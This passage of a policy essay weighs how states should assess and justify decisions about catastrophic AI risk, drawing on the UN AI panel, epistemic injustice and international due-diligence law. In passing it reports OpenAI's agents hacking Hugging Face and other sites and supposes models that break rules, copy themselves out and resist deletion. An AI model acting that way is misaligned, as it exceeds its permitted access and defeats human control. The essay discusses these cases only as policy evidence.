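The International AI Safety Report approaches much the same task differently. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text, and Bengio, as chair, was ultimately responsible for it. Like the UN panel, they made no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles for the process almost a year before the first edition, including that it should be "open and publicly known", except for confidential or classified matters.

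Disagreement among the report's contributors is useful. Kapoor belongs to the writing group, and Narayanan and Hinton are senior advisers. A minister who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about risk estimates therefore knows that the contributors included people likely to notice a weak argument. Being listed does not mean they endorse the report, which does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

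The two assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, two other members of the UN panel advised on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel repeatedly cites that report. If both reached the same conclusion about loss of control, the minister should give their agreement less weight than agreement between two independent assessments.

Governments have a much larger role in climate change assessments. They help decide which questions the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) examines, and they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it later. But political bargaining can weaken the wording, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

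Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel was run and which experts were chosen, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. According to the FAQ, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The IPCC's member states also agree on its rules of procedure, whereas the governments that created the AI panel could not agree on detailed rules and left them open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could add footnotes. Footnotes would let governments record their disagreement without giving them a veto over the science.

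### People disagree about procedures too

A critic can object that this only moves the dispute from the verdict to the procedure. If the minister distrusts the coalition's scientists, the minister may also distrust a panel that includes them, and appointing another panel to choose its members would not help.

People can often agree on a procedure while they disagree about its likely verdict, as both sides in a lawsuit can accept a judge. It helps if they agree before they know the result. If the coalition endorsed the UN panel only after reading its warnings, the minister would have good reason to call the choice rigged. A government that withdrew its support because of the warnings would be open to the same charge.

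Some disagreement will remain, and Estlund's theory requires only that qualified points of view accept the procedure. If the coalition called everyone who distrusts the panel unqualified, the theory would no longer protect dissenters. A fairer test is whether some change to the procedure would meet their objection. Publishing the members' interests would largely meet the complaints of Tucker and colleagues, and replacing one member would meet Ukraine's. The American objection in February concerned sovereignty and the UN's mandate, so an assessment outside the UN could in principle meet it. A government that rejects every possible assessor and proposes none of its own is refusing to have its view tested.

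Bias can also enter through the terms an assessment uses. The UN panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train them, and traces a shift in this direction through official definitions since 2019. The objection is sound, because someone who starts from the panel's definition will tend to look for the cause of an accident in the machine rather than in what the company did. A panel can reduce this problem by showing whether its conclusions still hold under a definition that includes the developers.

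### An assessment does not authorise a rule

Even if the panel were above suspicion and found that training runs above the cap carried a serious risk of catastrophe, that finding would not oblige the third country to obey the cap. A jury decides whether the defendant is guilty, but the legislature makes the law and the judge passes sentence. The UN panel has no power to make rules, and its members would have to break their terms of reference to endorse a rule. The coalition would have to justify separately how much risk it chose to accept and why it chose a cap over other measures.

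It is unclear what respecting an assessment requires, because Estlund's theory is about when people should comply with a decision they don't believe, and an assessment contains nothing to comply with. Requiring the minister to believe it would be too much, since a jury's critics don't have to believe its verdict either. The minister could reasonably be expected to start from the panel's findings in public argument and to explain any departure from them. If the panel finds that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, the minister can still oppose the cap, but can't keep telling people that one exists without producing it.

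The coalition has the same duty. If the panel concludes that the evidence does not support any particular probability of extinction, the coalition should stop presenting 10% as the scientific view.

### A theory made for citizens

Estlund had in mind people who live under one government and can vote on its laws. The third country's residents did not elect the UN panel's members and cannot remove them. Every member government, including theirs, has one vote in the General Assembly, whether its country has a billion people or ten thousand, and some of those governments do not represent their people at all.

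Part of Estlund's argument may carry over anyway. He imagines a flight attendant who tells a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger can't escape the duty to obey by refusing to accept the attendant's authority, because it would be wrong to refuse. Estlund calls this normative consent. A defender of the panel could say that a state which exposes others to a possible catastrophe would similarly be wrong to refuse a fair assessment of that risk.

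The comparison works better for the assessment than for the ban. Cooperating with a panel is a small burden for a government, which would have to answer questions, share some evidence and respond to findings, but could still disagree. Submitting to the cap would mean giving up a technology because another state decided it should. The passenger can also see the injured people, whereas the minister doubts that anyone is in danger. Normative consent may therefore oblige states to take part in a fair assessment, but it does little to show that they must obey the coalition.

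It also matters whose assessment it is. The draft treaty's technical body would belong to the coalition, and the United States or China could veto its decisions. The third country has far more reason to respect the UN panel, because its own scientists could apply to join and no state called for a vote on creating it.

### Evidence that comes too late

Careful procedures take time, and the harm may occur before they are finished. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, they may be unable to act on it. Bengio and colleagues use the same term and also note that governments that act hastily may become stuck with measures that do not work.

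The UN panel can work faster than the IPCC. It published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about nine weeks after the company disclosed the breach, though in an advance, unedited version. Oweke observes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The next annual report is due in May 2027, and a minister might reasonably give it more weight than the brief.

Waiting for consensus is not neutral either. A panel that reports a danger only when nearly all its members agree will raise fewer false alarms and miss more disasters. That is a choice about inductive risk, and members who see it as scientific caution may not notice they are making it. The panel could avoid much of the problem by reporting early what each group of members thinks and how confident they are.

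A proponent might argue that the coalition can't safely wait for any panel. The dilemma alone does not support this, because it arises for every new technology whose harms, if any, would take time to appear. It does support deciding in advance how to act on incomplete findings. The coalition could, for example, adopt a temporary limit that lapses unless the panel's next report supports the claims behind it. The minister might still object, but to a measure whose grounds the panel was going to check. If the coalition is right that catastrophe could come before the next report, even this would be too slow, and the coalition would be acting without the justification a procedure can give.

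### What an assessment needs

The theory and its troubles point to five features that an assessment should have before someone who rejects the risk has reason to respect its result:

1. **Rules before results.** The assessors publish how they weigh evidence, what counts as consensus and how they handle dissent before anyone knows their conclusions.
2. **A choice of assessors that neither side controls.** Informed doubters take part, at least as reviewers, and the members do not all depend on the same training or sources.
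3. **Open interests.** Each assessor's interests and each donor's contribution are public, and assessors withdraw where they have a conflict.
4. **Visible disagreement.** The report gives the evidence and reasons on each side of a dispute, and keeps findings about likelihood apart from views about how much risk to accept.
5. **Claims that can fail.** The assessors make some dated predictions about nearer events, so that people can learn whether their judgement beats chance.

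Informed doubters should not get a fixed share of the seats. A quota would reward people for holding on to an opinion, and would have given climate deniers a place on the IPCC however weak their arguments were. It is enough to let some of the best critics read the drafts and publish their objections beside the report.

When the UN panel published its preliminary report, it fell furthest short of these standards on disclosing interests and showing disagreement. The members could address both problems without a new treaty, by publishing their own declarations of interests and by describing their disagreements in the report due in May 2027. Until they do, the minister has reason to accept the findings that outsiders can check, and may fairly treat the panel's broader warnings as the opinion of 40 well-qualified people.

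## Claims of epistemic injustice on both sides

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, and each side could claim to have suffered it. A minister who treats the UN panel's broader warnings as mere opinion may be weighing the evidence carefully, or may just dislike the sort of people who give such warnings. Researchers in the third country may object that nobody asked them which dangers of AI they worry about.

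### When disbelief is a wrong

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its best-known form. In *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), she says that a hearer commits this injustice by giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." But Marge did have facts to support it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts, because Ripley had rings that her fiancé had told her he would never take off.

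Being disbelieved is not by itself an injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up a new acquaintance online, takes him for a doctor, and so gives little weight to his views on ethics. The acquaintance is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker thinks the philosopher has made an innocent error, and that even a careless web search would not have made it a testimonial injustice. Hearers owe speakers credibility that matches the evidence that they are telling the truth. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration still disbelieved each other after eight weeks, and nothing suggests that either group wronged the other.

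Hermeneutical injustice occurs when prejudice in a society leaves people without shared concepts for an important part of their own experience. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women who suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong, even to themselves, whereas lacking the concept did not harm their harassers.

Fricker does not usually count excess credibility as an injustice, because overrating people doesn't insult them as knowers and credibility is not scarce in the way money is. She makes an exception for a member of a ruling elite whom others flatter for so long that he becomes closed-minded. Later critics think she should have counted more cases, and her own main example supports them. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury in 1930s Alabama must choose between the word of Tom Robinson, a black man, and that of the white woman who accuses him of rape. Fricker calls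 the trial a zero-sum contest. When two people contradict each other, believing one too readily means believing the other too little. A minister who hears an AI executive and a call-centre worker disagree about what AI will do is in much the same position as the jury.

People can also be wronged before they have said anything. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes participatory injustice, in which others bar someone from taking part in an inquiry, and contributory injustice, in which listeners refuse to use the concepts they would need to understand a contribution. It also describes epistemic domination, in which one party controls what evidence another can see. A company that decides which records its assessors may publish has some of this power. Having such power is not always wrong, since parents also control what evidence their children see.

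To tell injustice from ordinary disbelief, we can ask whether the hearer doubts the speaker because of the speaker's identity or because of the evidence. If the hearer would believe a different sort of person who made the same statement with the same support, identity probably explains the doubt. If the hearer would still doubt the original speaker given much better evidence, a lack of evidence was not the reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Solomon, a boy from a remote community who has only ever heard that women are bad at abstract thought. He is merely mistaken at first, but becomes prejudiced if he still believes this at university, surrounded by very capable women.

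The test is harder to apply when a fact about the speaker is itself evidence. Belonging to an intellectual community falls somewhere between owning shares in a company, which gives someone a motive to mislead, and having a foreign accent, which doesn't. A hearer may fairly give less weight to the agreement of people who all learned about AI risk from the same teachers, without thinking any of them dishonest or stupid.

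### Who studies catastrophe

The charge that catastrophe assessments wrong other people starts from who produces them and what they value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that one outlook has dominated the study of existential risk, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines three views:

- Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, so more happy lives are better.
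- Transhumanism sees value in people developing into beings with far greater abilities.
- Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

Both critics worked inside the field. When they published the first version of their argument (Cremer and Kemp 2021), Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

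Cremer and Kemp's most important point is about how the field defines existential catastrophe. It mostly follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who includes both extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. On this definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree. A claim such as "the risk of existential catastrophe is 10%" may therefore combine a forecast with an opinion about what humanity's future is for.

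They offer some evidence that the outlook is unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, according to Cremer and Kemp, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

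This criticism affects some estimates much more than others. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about outcomes that almost anyone would call a disaster, whatever they think of transhumanism. Someone could accept everything Cremer and Kemp say about definitions and still answer 5%. Their criticism applies more strongly to decisions about which dangers deserve money and attention, because a researcher who mainly values the far future will rank dangers differently from one who mainly values people now alive.

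*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) measured who writes about these risks. In July 2024, the researchers searched an open database and found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications, and those in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially. The vast majority of authors are in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 75% of the authors are men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman.

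Kemp co-wrote the review, so it does not independently support his earlier complaint, but anyone can check the count because the data and code are public. The count covers climate change, pandemics and other dangers as well as AI. It also depends on two English phrases, so a researcher in Bangladesh who studies deadly floods but never writes "existential risk" would not appear in it. The figures therefore describe researchers who use the field's vocabulary, a narrower group than those who study large disasters.

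An uneven spread of research across countries does not prove that anyone has suffered an injustice, since people in some countries may simply prefer to study other things. But Jehn and colleagues point out that a few organisations produce much of the work, which makes it difficult for researchers outside the United States and the United Kingdom to enter the field. Distance and lack of money can create this obstacle without anyone's prejudice, in which case it would not count as epistemic injustice on Fricker's original account. Mollema notes that later work, including some of Fricker's own, also recognises injustice in how a society distributes goods such as education and expertise. Researchers outside those two countries have a better case for claiming injustice by that wider standard.

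### The view from the Global South

A second version of the charge is that the assessments leave out some dangers. Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that discussion of existential risk reflects the worries of rich countries. In their view, AI already exposes people in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to hazards of equal size and moral importance.

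Their examples are military, economic and environmental. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used autonomous weapons against retreating fighters. Chatbots threaten call-centre jobs in countries such as the Philippines, where laid-off workers may have little social insurance. Mining for AI hardware damages land in the Global South, and much of the electronic waste ends up there too.

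Singh and Vale think a risk depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard itself, so a shock that one country absorbs could destroy communities in another. They also borrow a distinction between "sexy" risks and the rest. A sexy risk, such as superintelligence, is easy to picture, strikes suddenly and involves technology, often in a way that flatters human ingenuity. Toxic waste seeping into a village's water has none of these features.

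Filipino workers have words for losing their jobs, and survivors of a drone attack can describe what happened to them, so this is probably not hermeneutical injustice. But the people who assess AI risks may not count these harms as AI risks or include them in their assessments. That is closer to contributory injustice, at least where the assessors know of the omission and refuse to correct it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news coverage, discusses a similar criticism of existing risk assessments, that they rely heavily on developers and on experts from the Global North and so may miss risks that arise elsewhere.

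The claim that the harms are equally large is harder to accept. Wars and mass unemployment are terrible, but extinction would kill the people who suffer them along with everyone else. Singh and Vale could fairly answer that these harms are happening now, while extinction may never happen. But the comparison then depends on how likely extinction is, which a complaint about who was heard cannot settle.

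### Warnings as a sales pitch

People who warn of catastrophe also complain that others won't give them a fair hearing. Their critics call them cultists, people in a panic, or salesmen. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation made headlines in September 2026, seems to have expected to be called a salesman. He wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

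Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in the Fortune article *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at about a trillion dollars. Investors at that price want extremely powerful technology, and an AI that could end civilisation is presumably also capable of useful work. Serazio says that the warnings help the sale "intentional or not" and that the risks may be real. His argument passes the test because it would apply to anyone with the same financial interest and leaves open whether the warning is true.

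A speaker's financial interest gives listeners more reason to discount a warning that rests on testimony than one that rests on an argument. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a figure for the risk of extinction without showing how he got there, listeners have to rely on his judgement, so his employer matters. If he explains why an AI agent might break rules to reach its goal, they can check the explanation themselves, whatever his salary.

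The interests don't all favour alarm, either. AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings, and Coxon had left the company whose product he was supposedly promoting. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's estimate, sells the chips that a cap on training would affect. A minister who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its planned listing should discount Huang's reassurance for a similar reason.

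In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Lennard also raises the executives' financial interests, but says guessing what they really believe would waste time. Lennard's main point is that talk of extinction lets them avoid dealing with harms that people already know about. The warnings came just as Americans were organising against data centres and AI in classrooms. It is reasonable for voters to notice that timing, but the warnings could be convenient for the executives and still be true.

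Elsewhere in the article, Lennard goes further, calling the warnings "millenarian" and finding the usual story about AI "thick with theological overtones". This likens the people giving the warnings to a doomsday sect and invites readers to dismiss the argument because of who makes it. Sects have often kept their faith after a predicted date passed, so the comparison could become a fair criticism if Lennard asked what evidence would change the proponents' minds. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration did name some findings that would lower their estimates.

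In his column *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) mixes the two kinds of criticism. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the breach of Hugging Face, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have pressed him for more. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the breach on OpenAI's poor security. These objections would apply equally to a speaker Ball admired.

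"Fantasies" and "hyperventilating" are different, because they describe the speakers' state of mind and leave readers nothing to check. The column's claim that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable is partly fair, since employees have interests of their own and may absorb their colleagues' assumptions. But giving less weight to everything they say ignores what they have seen inside the companies. Giving less weight only to their unexplained numbers would avoid that problem.

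Insults come from both sides. Ball reports that the American senator Bernie Sanders, citing Hinton, told the BBC that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings. Hinton's Nobel Prize is an excellent reason to trust him about neural networks but a much weaker reason to trust him about the fate of humanity. Anyone who treats the prize as settling the matter gives him too much credibility and the researchers who disagree with him too little.

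The executives are hard to see as victims of testimonial injustice. The photograph above Serazio's article shows Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outside the White House after AI executives met the President, and few people get a better hearing. Fricker separates systematic injustice, which affects people in many areas of life, from incidental injustice, which is confined to one setting. A junior safety researcher whose work reviewers reject because they think the whole field is a cult could suffer the incidental kind, though that would depend on whether they had read the work and found something wrong with it.

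Proponents do not suffer hermeneutical injustice merely because many people have never heard of instrumental convergence. People suffer that injustice when prejudice keeps them from describing their own experience, and instrumental convergence is a concept about how future machines might behave.

### Concern about extinction in the Global South

Both complaints tend to treat fear of extinction as something that belongs to rich technologists. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, do not fit either account. Their team includes an undergraduate at Strathmore University in Kenya and the coordinator of the ILINA Program, which researches AI safety. They argue that AI able to match or surpass people at economically valuable work could harm the Global South in six ways:

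- a much harsher economy
- more destructive wars
- lasting authoritarian rule
- manipulation on a scale nobody has seen before
- deeper cultural subordination
- AI that does not follow human values, with heavy loss of life and possibly extinction

Singh and Vale would accept much of this list. Abungu and colleagues expect companies in rich countries to automate work they now send abroad, which would take away the South's main advantage, cheap labour. They also describe how a technology built elsewhere can overwhelm a country with weak institutions. In Myanmar, the share of people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to roughly 44% by 2020. The new platforms brought information and business, but people also used them to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. Abungu and colleagues see extinction as one more danger that the South shares, and they think people can worry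 about it and still worry about jobs or war.

A critic might say that they learned this fear in the North. Cecil Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of the centre where Kemp worked, and another member of the team works at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. These ties suggest that their view is not fully independent of the field that Cremer and Kemp criticise, but it would be unfair to assume that they are only repeating Northern ideas and leave their arguments unread. That would mean deciding in advance what people from the Global South are allowed to worry about, which is close to what Singh and Vale object to.

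The coalition could misuse the paper too, by presenting it as the voice of the Global South. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries there, each with a diverse society, and do not claim to speak for them.

### What a proven injustice shows

Physical evidence, not the jury's racism, showed that Tom Robinson was innocent. Whoever beat his accuser had led with the left fist, and a machinery accident had disabled Robinson's left arm when he was a boy. A court that discovered the jurors' prejudice would have had good reason to order a new trial, but the new jury would still have needed to hear the evidence about his arm.

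The same is true of a risk estimate. Suppose 60 assessors working for the coalition give an average estimate of 10%, and the minister then learns that the organisers turned away 40 qualified researchers out of prejudice. The average for all 100 would have been 6.8% if those 40 had averaged 2%, and 14% if they had averaged 20%. Until somebody asks them for their estimates, the minister has reason to trust the 10% less, but no reason to replace it with a lower number. Cremer and Kemp accept that this applies to their own criticism, writing that how representative an outlook is "says nothing about" whether it is right.

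Excluding people can sometimes hide evidence that clearly favours one side. If the organisers had ignored an engineer's report of an AI system that resisted being shut down, hearing the engineer should probably raise the risk estimate. The report itself would justify the increase, just as it would if it came from someone they had always respected.

A proven injustice affects legitimacy more than it affects the estimate. Excluding people out of prejudice makes the procedure less fair and less reliable, so the third country has less reason to respect the result, even if the estimate is correct. The coalition would have to let the excluded researchers submit their evidence and then reconsider its conclusion. Likewise, if the minister dismissed the coalition's researchers because they seemed like cultists, the minister owes them a proper hearing, but that dismissal does not oblige the minister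 to accept the cap.

### When the charge replaces the argument

One objection is that either side can use a charge of epistemic injustice to avoid argument. A proponent can attribute every doubt to prejudice against people who worry, and a minister can call every estimate colonial. Each would then be explaining a belief by the kind of person who holds it, which is what they accuse the other of doing. The charge is also difficult to disprove, because people can be prejudiced without knowing it.

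Fricker's own remedy is a virtue in hearers, who notice when prejudice may be affecting their judgment and correct for it. In cases of hermeneutical injustice, they also give extra credibility to a speaker who has to explain something with inadequate concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even the best hearers will have this virtue only in part. It is little help between governments, since the coalition can't inspect the minister's conscience. If assessors gave extra credibility to everyone who alleged prejudice, both sides would allege it.

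A more direct answer to the objection would be to require anyone who alleges epistemic injustice to name the person or evidence that the assessors ignored, and to require the assessors to reply publicly to the substance. A complaint that the assessment left out Filipino call centres could then succeed, and so could a complaint that reviewers mocked a safety paper without reading it, but a general complaint about doomers or colonialists would give the assessors nothing to answer.

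Second, assessors could read each argument and record a judgement of it before learning who wrote it. They would need the name later to weigh any testimony, because the writer's interests and expertise matter for testimony. If they changed their judgement of the argument itself after learning the name, they would have to explain why.

Other remedies address the grievances behind the charge. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good, and to let a much wider range of people judge the field's policy proposals. An assessment could follow the first suggestion by reporting separately on extinction, mass death and lost livelihoods, so that no single definition of catastrophe determines which of them counts. Jehn and colleagues recommend giving higher priority to geographic diversity. The coalition could do so by paying researchers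 in the third country to do their own assessment, with access to the same evidence. These researchers might still reach the minister's conclusion, but the coalition would then have their reasons to respond to.

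## What states that reject the risk owe in return

So far the coalition has had to do most of the explaining, because it wants to coerce people. Suppose instead that it drops the ban and the company in the third country trains its model. If the minister is wrong about the danger, people in Peru and Poland could die because of a decision by a government they didn't elect. They can ask the minister for reasons, just as the minister asked the coalition. The duty to answer them is the reciprocal burden, and the argument for it has four steps:

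1. A state that permits the development of advanced AI exposes people abroad to whatever danger it carries.
2. Exposing people to a serious danger requires a justification that they could accept.
3. A very low estimate of the danger doesn't provide one by itself, because informed people dispute low estimates as well as high ones.
4. So the state must justify its policy to people abroad, even if it believes the danger is negligible.

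People abroad already bear some of AI's smaller risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) mentions an Australian government portal among the sites that OpenAI's agents hacked. Australians have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI.

### When imposing a risk needs a justification

The philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff explain in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012) that a simple right not to face any risk from others would be unworkable. Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Drivers might hit pedestrians, and dinner guests might bring infections. If everyone could veto any risk they faced, people could do almost nothing, which they call the problem of paralysis. A rule could instead allow any risk whose total benefits outweigh its total harms, but then one group might get the benefits while another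 faces the danger. Contractualists ask whether anyone exposed to the risk could reasonably reject the practice that creates it. Most pedestrians can accept driving, because they also ride in cars and buses and buy goods that arrive by lorry.

It is harder to give a farmer in Malawi a reason of this kind for training frontier models. The farmer may get little from the models and would die with everyone else if one caused human extinction. Cheap medicine or better harvests could provide such a reason, but someone would have to show that these benefits would reach Malawi.

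The minister might say that none of this applies, because nobody is exposed to a danger that doesn't exist. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek treats risk as depending on the available evidence, not on how things turn out. A hunter who is sure that a thicket is empty should have good grounds for that belief before firing into it, even if the belief turns out to be true. Oberdiek also explains why a risk can wrong people it never harms. He compares imposing a risk to setting a trap on a path. A walker who happens to go another way is unhurt but has lost a safe option.

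Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, holds that people have a "right to justification", which entitles them to reciprocal and general reasons for the norms and powers they are subject to. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim what they deny to others, or assume that others share their interests and values. Generality means that nobody may exclude the objections of anyone affected. Forst's principle doesn't automatically apply to letting a company train a model, since that is not the same as ruling over Peruvians. But if the danger is real, the minister is deciding whether they live, and a minister who demands reasons from the coalition has little ground for refusing to give reasons in return.

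### Objections to the burden

One objection is that liberty is the default, so whoever wants to restrict freedom has to produce the evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. They are right about restrictions, but the reciprocal burden requires the state to explain its policy, not the company to stop. Similarly, people downstream of a paper mill may ask what its owner puts in the river even if he may assume that he is free to make paper.

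If the minister gave no answer, that alone wouldn't justify imposing the coalition's ban. But the minister could no longer credibly complain that the coalition had failed to give reasons. The country's residents could still make that complaint, because they never refused to give reasons themselves.

Another worry is that anyone who raises an alarm could then demand an answer. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, considered the fear baseless but published a safety assessment. Its main argument was that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and the Earth is still here. A handful of physicists could write this answer and others could check it.

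Poorly supported warnings are usually easy to answer, and a government can do so in one sentence if the warning doesn't explain how the disaster could happen. Warnings of AI catastrophe need a longer answer because their proponents describe how it might happen, researchers have observed some of the steps, and no natural precedent shows whether such a catastrophe would occur.

The most practical objection is that most states lack the experts and computers to assess frontier systems. This is true, and it would be unfair to demand that Malawi test American models. A state should answer for what it controls and can find out.

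### How much each state owes

| State | What it controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts leading developers | How companies train, test and release new systems | Its own assessment, continuous monitoring and prompt notice to others |
| Hosts data centres | Who runs large jobs on its territory | Records of large training runs, and a working way to stop them |
| Only uses AI | What its agencies and companies deploy | Reports of incidents, and reasons for the positions it takes in negotiations |

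A state that lacks its own assessors can rely on an outside assessment, such as the UN panel's, if it says which findings it accepts and why.

Sometimes another state controls the data centres on a country's territory. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes a new rule under which data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence to supply advanced American chips to customers there. The rule is meant to keep China from using computing power abroad. To the extent that Washington decides who may use a data centre in Malaysia, it takes over part of Malaysia's burden.

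The third country in the example hosts a developer, but not a leading one. By late 2026 a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 is well behind the best, so the country's government could learn a lot from tests others have already run on stronger systems.

### What a good answer would contain

A minister who took the burden seriously could begin with a short public statement. The minister might put the chance that the model being trained causes a catastrophe below one in a million, on the grounds that stronger models have been in use elsewhere for over a year and people have kept control of them. The statement would also describe evidence that would change the government's mind, such as an independent test in which a model of this size copied itself to outside computers and resisted deletion. It would name the agency that monitors the training run and commit the government to telling affected countries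 about any serious incident within three days.

A minister who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probability estimates could leave out the estimate and keep the rest, because the reasons matter more. The minister could also show good faith by saying what evidence would count, as the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration did.

To give notice of incidents, a state has to monitor for them. If a government had relied on OpenAI to report the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it would have learned of the attack first from Hugging Face.

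### Due diligence in international law

International law already imposes duties of roughly this kind. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them, and the two states disputed the risk. The Court said that if an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, general international law now requires the state to assess the project's environmental impact beforehand and monitor its effects afterwards. It found that Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved that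 the one mill in operation caused unlawful pollution, and the mill stayed open.

States that reject the risk have a burden with much the same structure. Uruguay wronged Argentina by failing to inform it properly, even though Argentina could not prove the harm it feared. The Court also declined to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay as a precaution. By analogy, the minister has to assess the model and explain the policy, but doesn't have to prove that the model is harmless.

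The minister probably could not skip the assessment by declaring that there is no risk. In a 2015 judgment about a road that Costa Rica had built along its border with Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state must first find out whether its project carries a risk of significant harm. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. That standard suits the AI dispute because plausible indications are what the coalition can offer.

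The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change called the required diligence "stringent". It said that a state can breach its duty by failing to regulate private companies, and that what a state must do depends partly on its capabilities, which supports asking more of the United States than of Malawi. But the Court could rely on the IPCC's reports as the best available science, and there are no comparable findings on the risk of human extinction from AI. The minister's lawyers could add that advisory opinions do not bind, and that these environmental duties developed around rivers, seabeds and the atmosphere. The duties show that states have accepted such burdens for other disputed risks, but not that the law already imposes one for AI.

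### What the American president said

The United States has the heaviest burden because it hosts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Between September and November 2026, President Trump gave several kinds of reasons for his policy, but only a few concerned the risk.

Constantin reports that when Trump was asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said he had none. The "hoax" posts followed four days later. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. In doing so, he made a claim about the people who give warnings, not about the risk.

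Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump also asked why AI firms want regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". It is a good question, but it counts against his claim that the fears are a hoax, because executives have less to gain from exaggerating the danger if the rules would ruin their companies. He also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This at least names a safeguard, but people abroad can't vote for it, and it lasts only as long as his term.

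He came closest to giving a reason that addressed the risk itself on 21 September. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes him as objecting that "the same people" had said "We'll all be dead". A record of failed predictions is relevant evidence, but to make an argument from it, the administration would have to say who predicted what and whether the same people are giving the warnings now.

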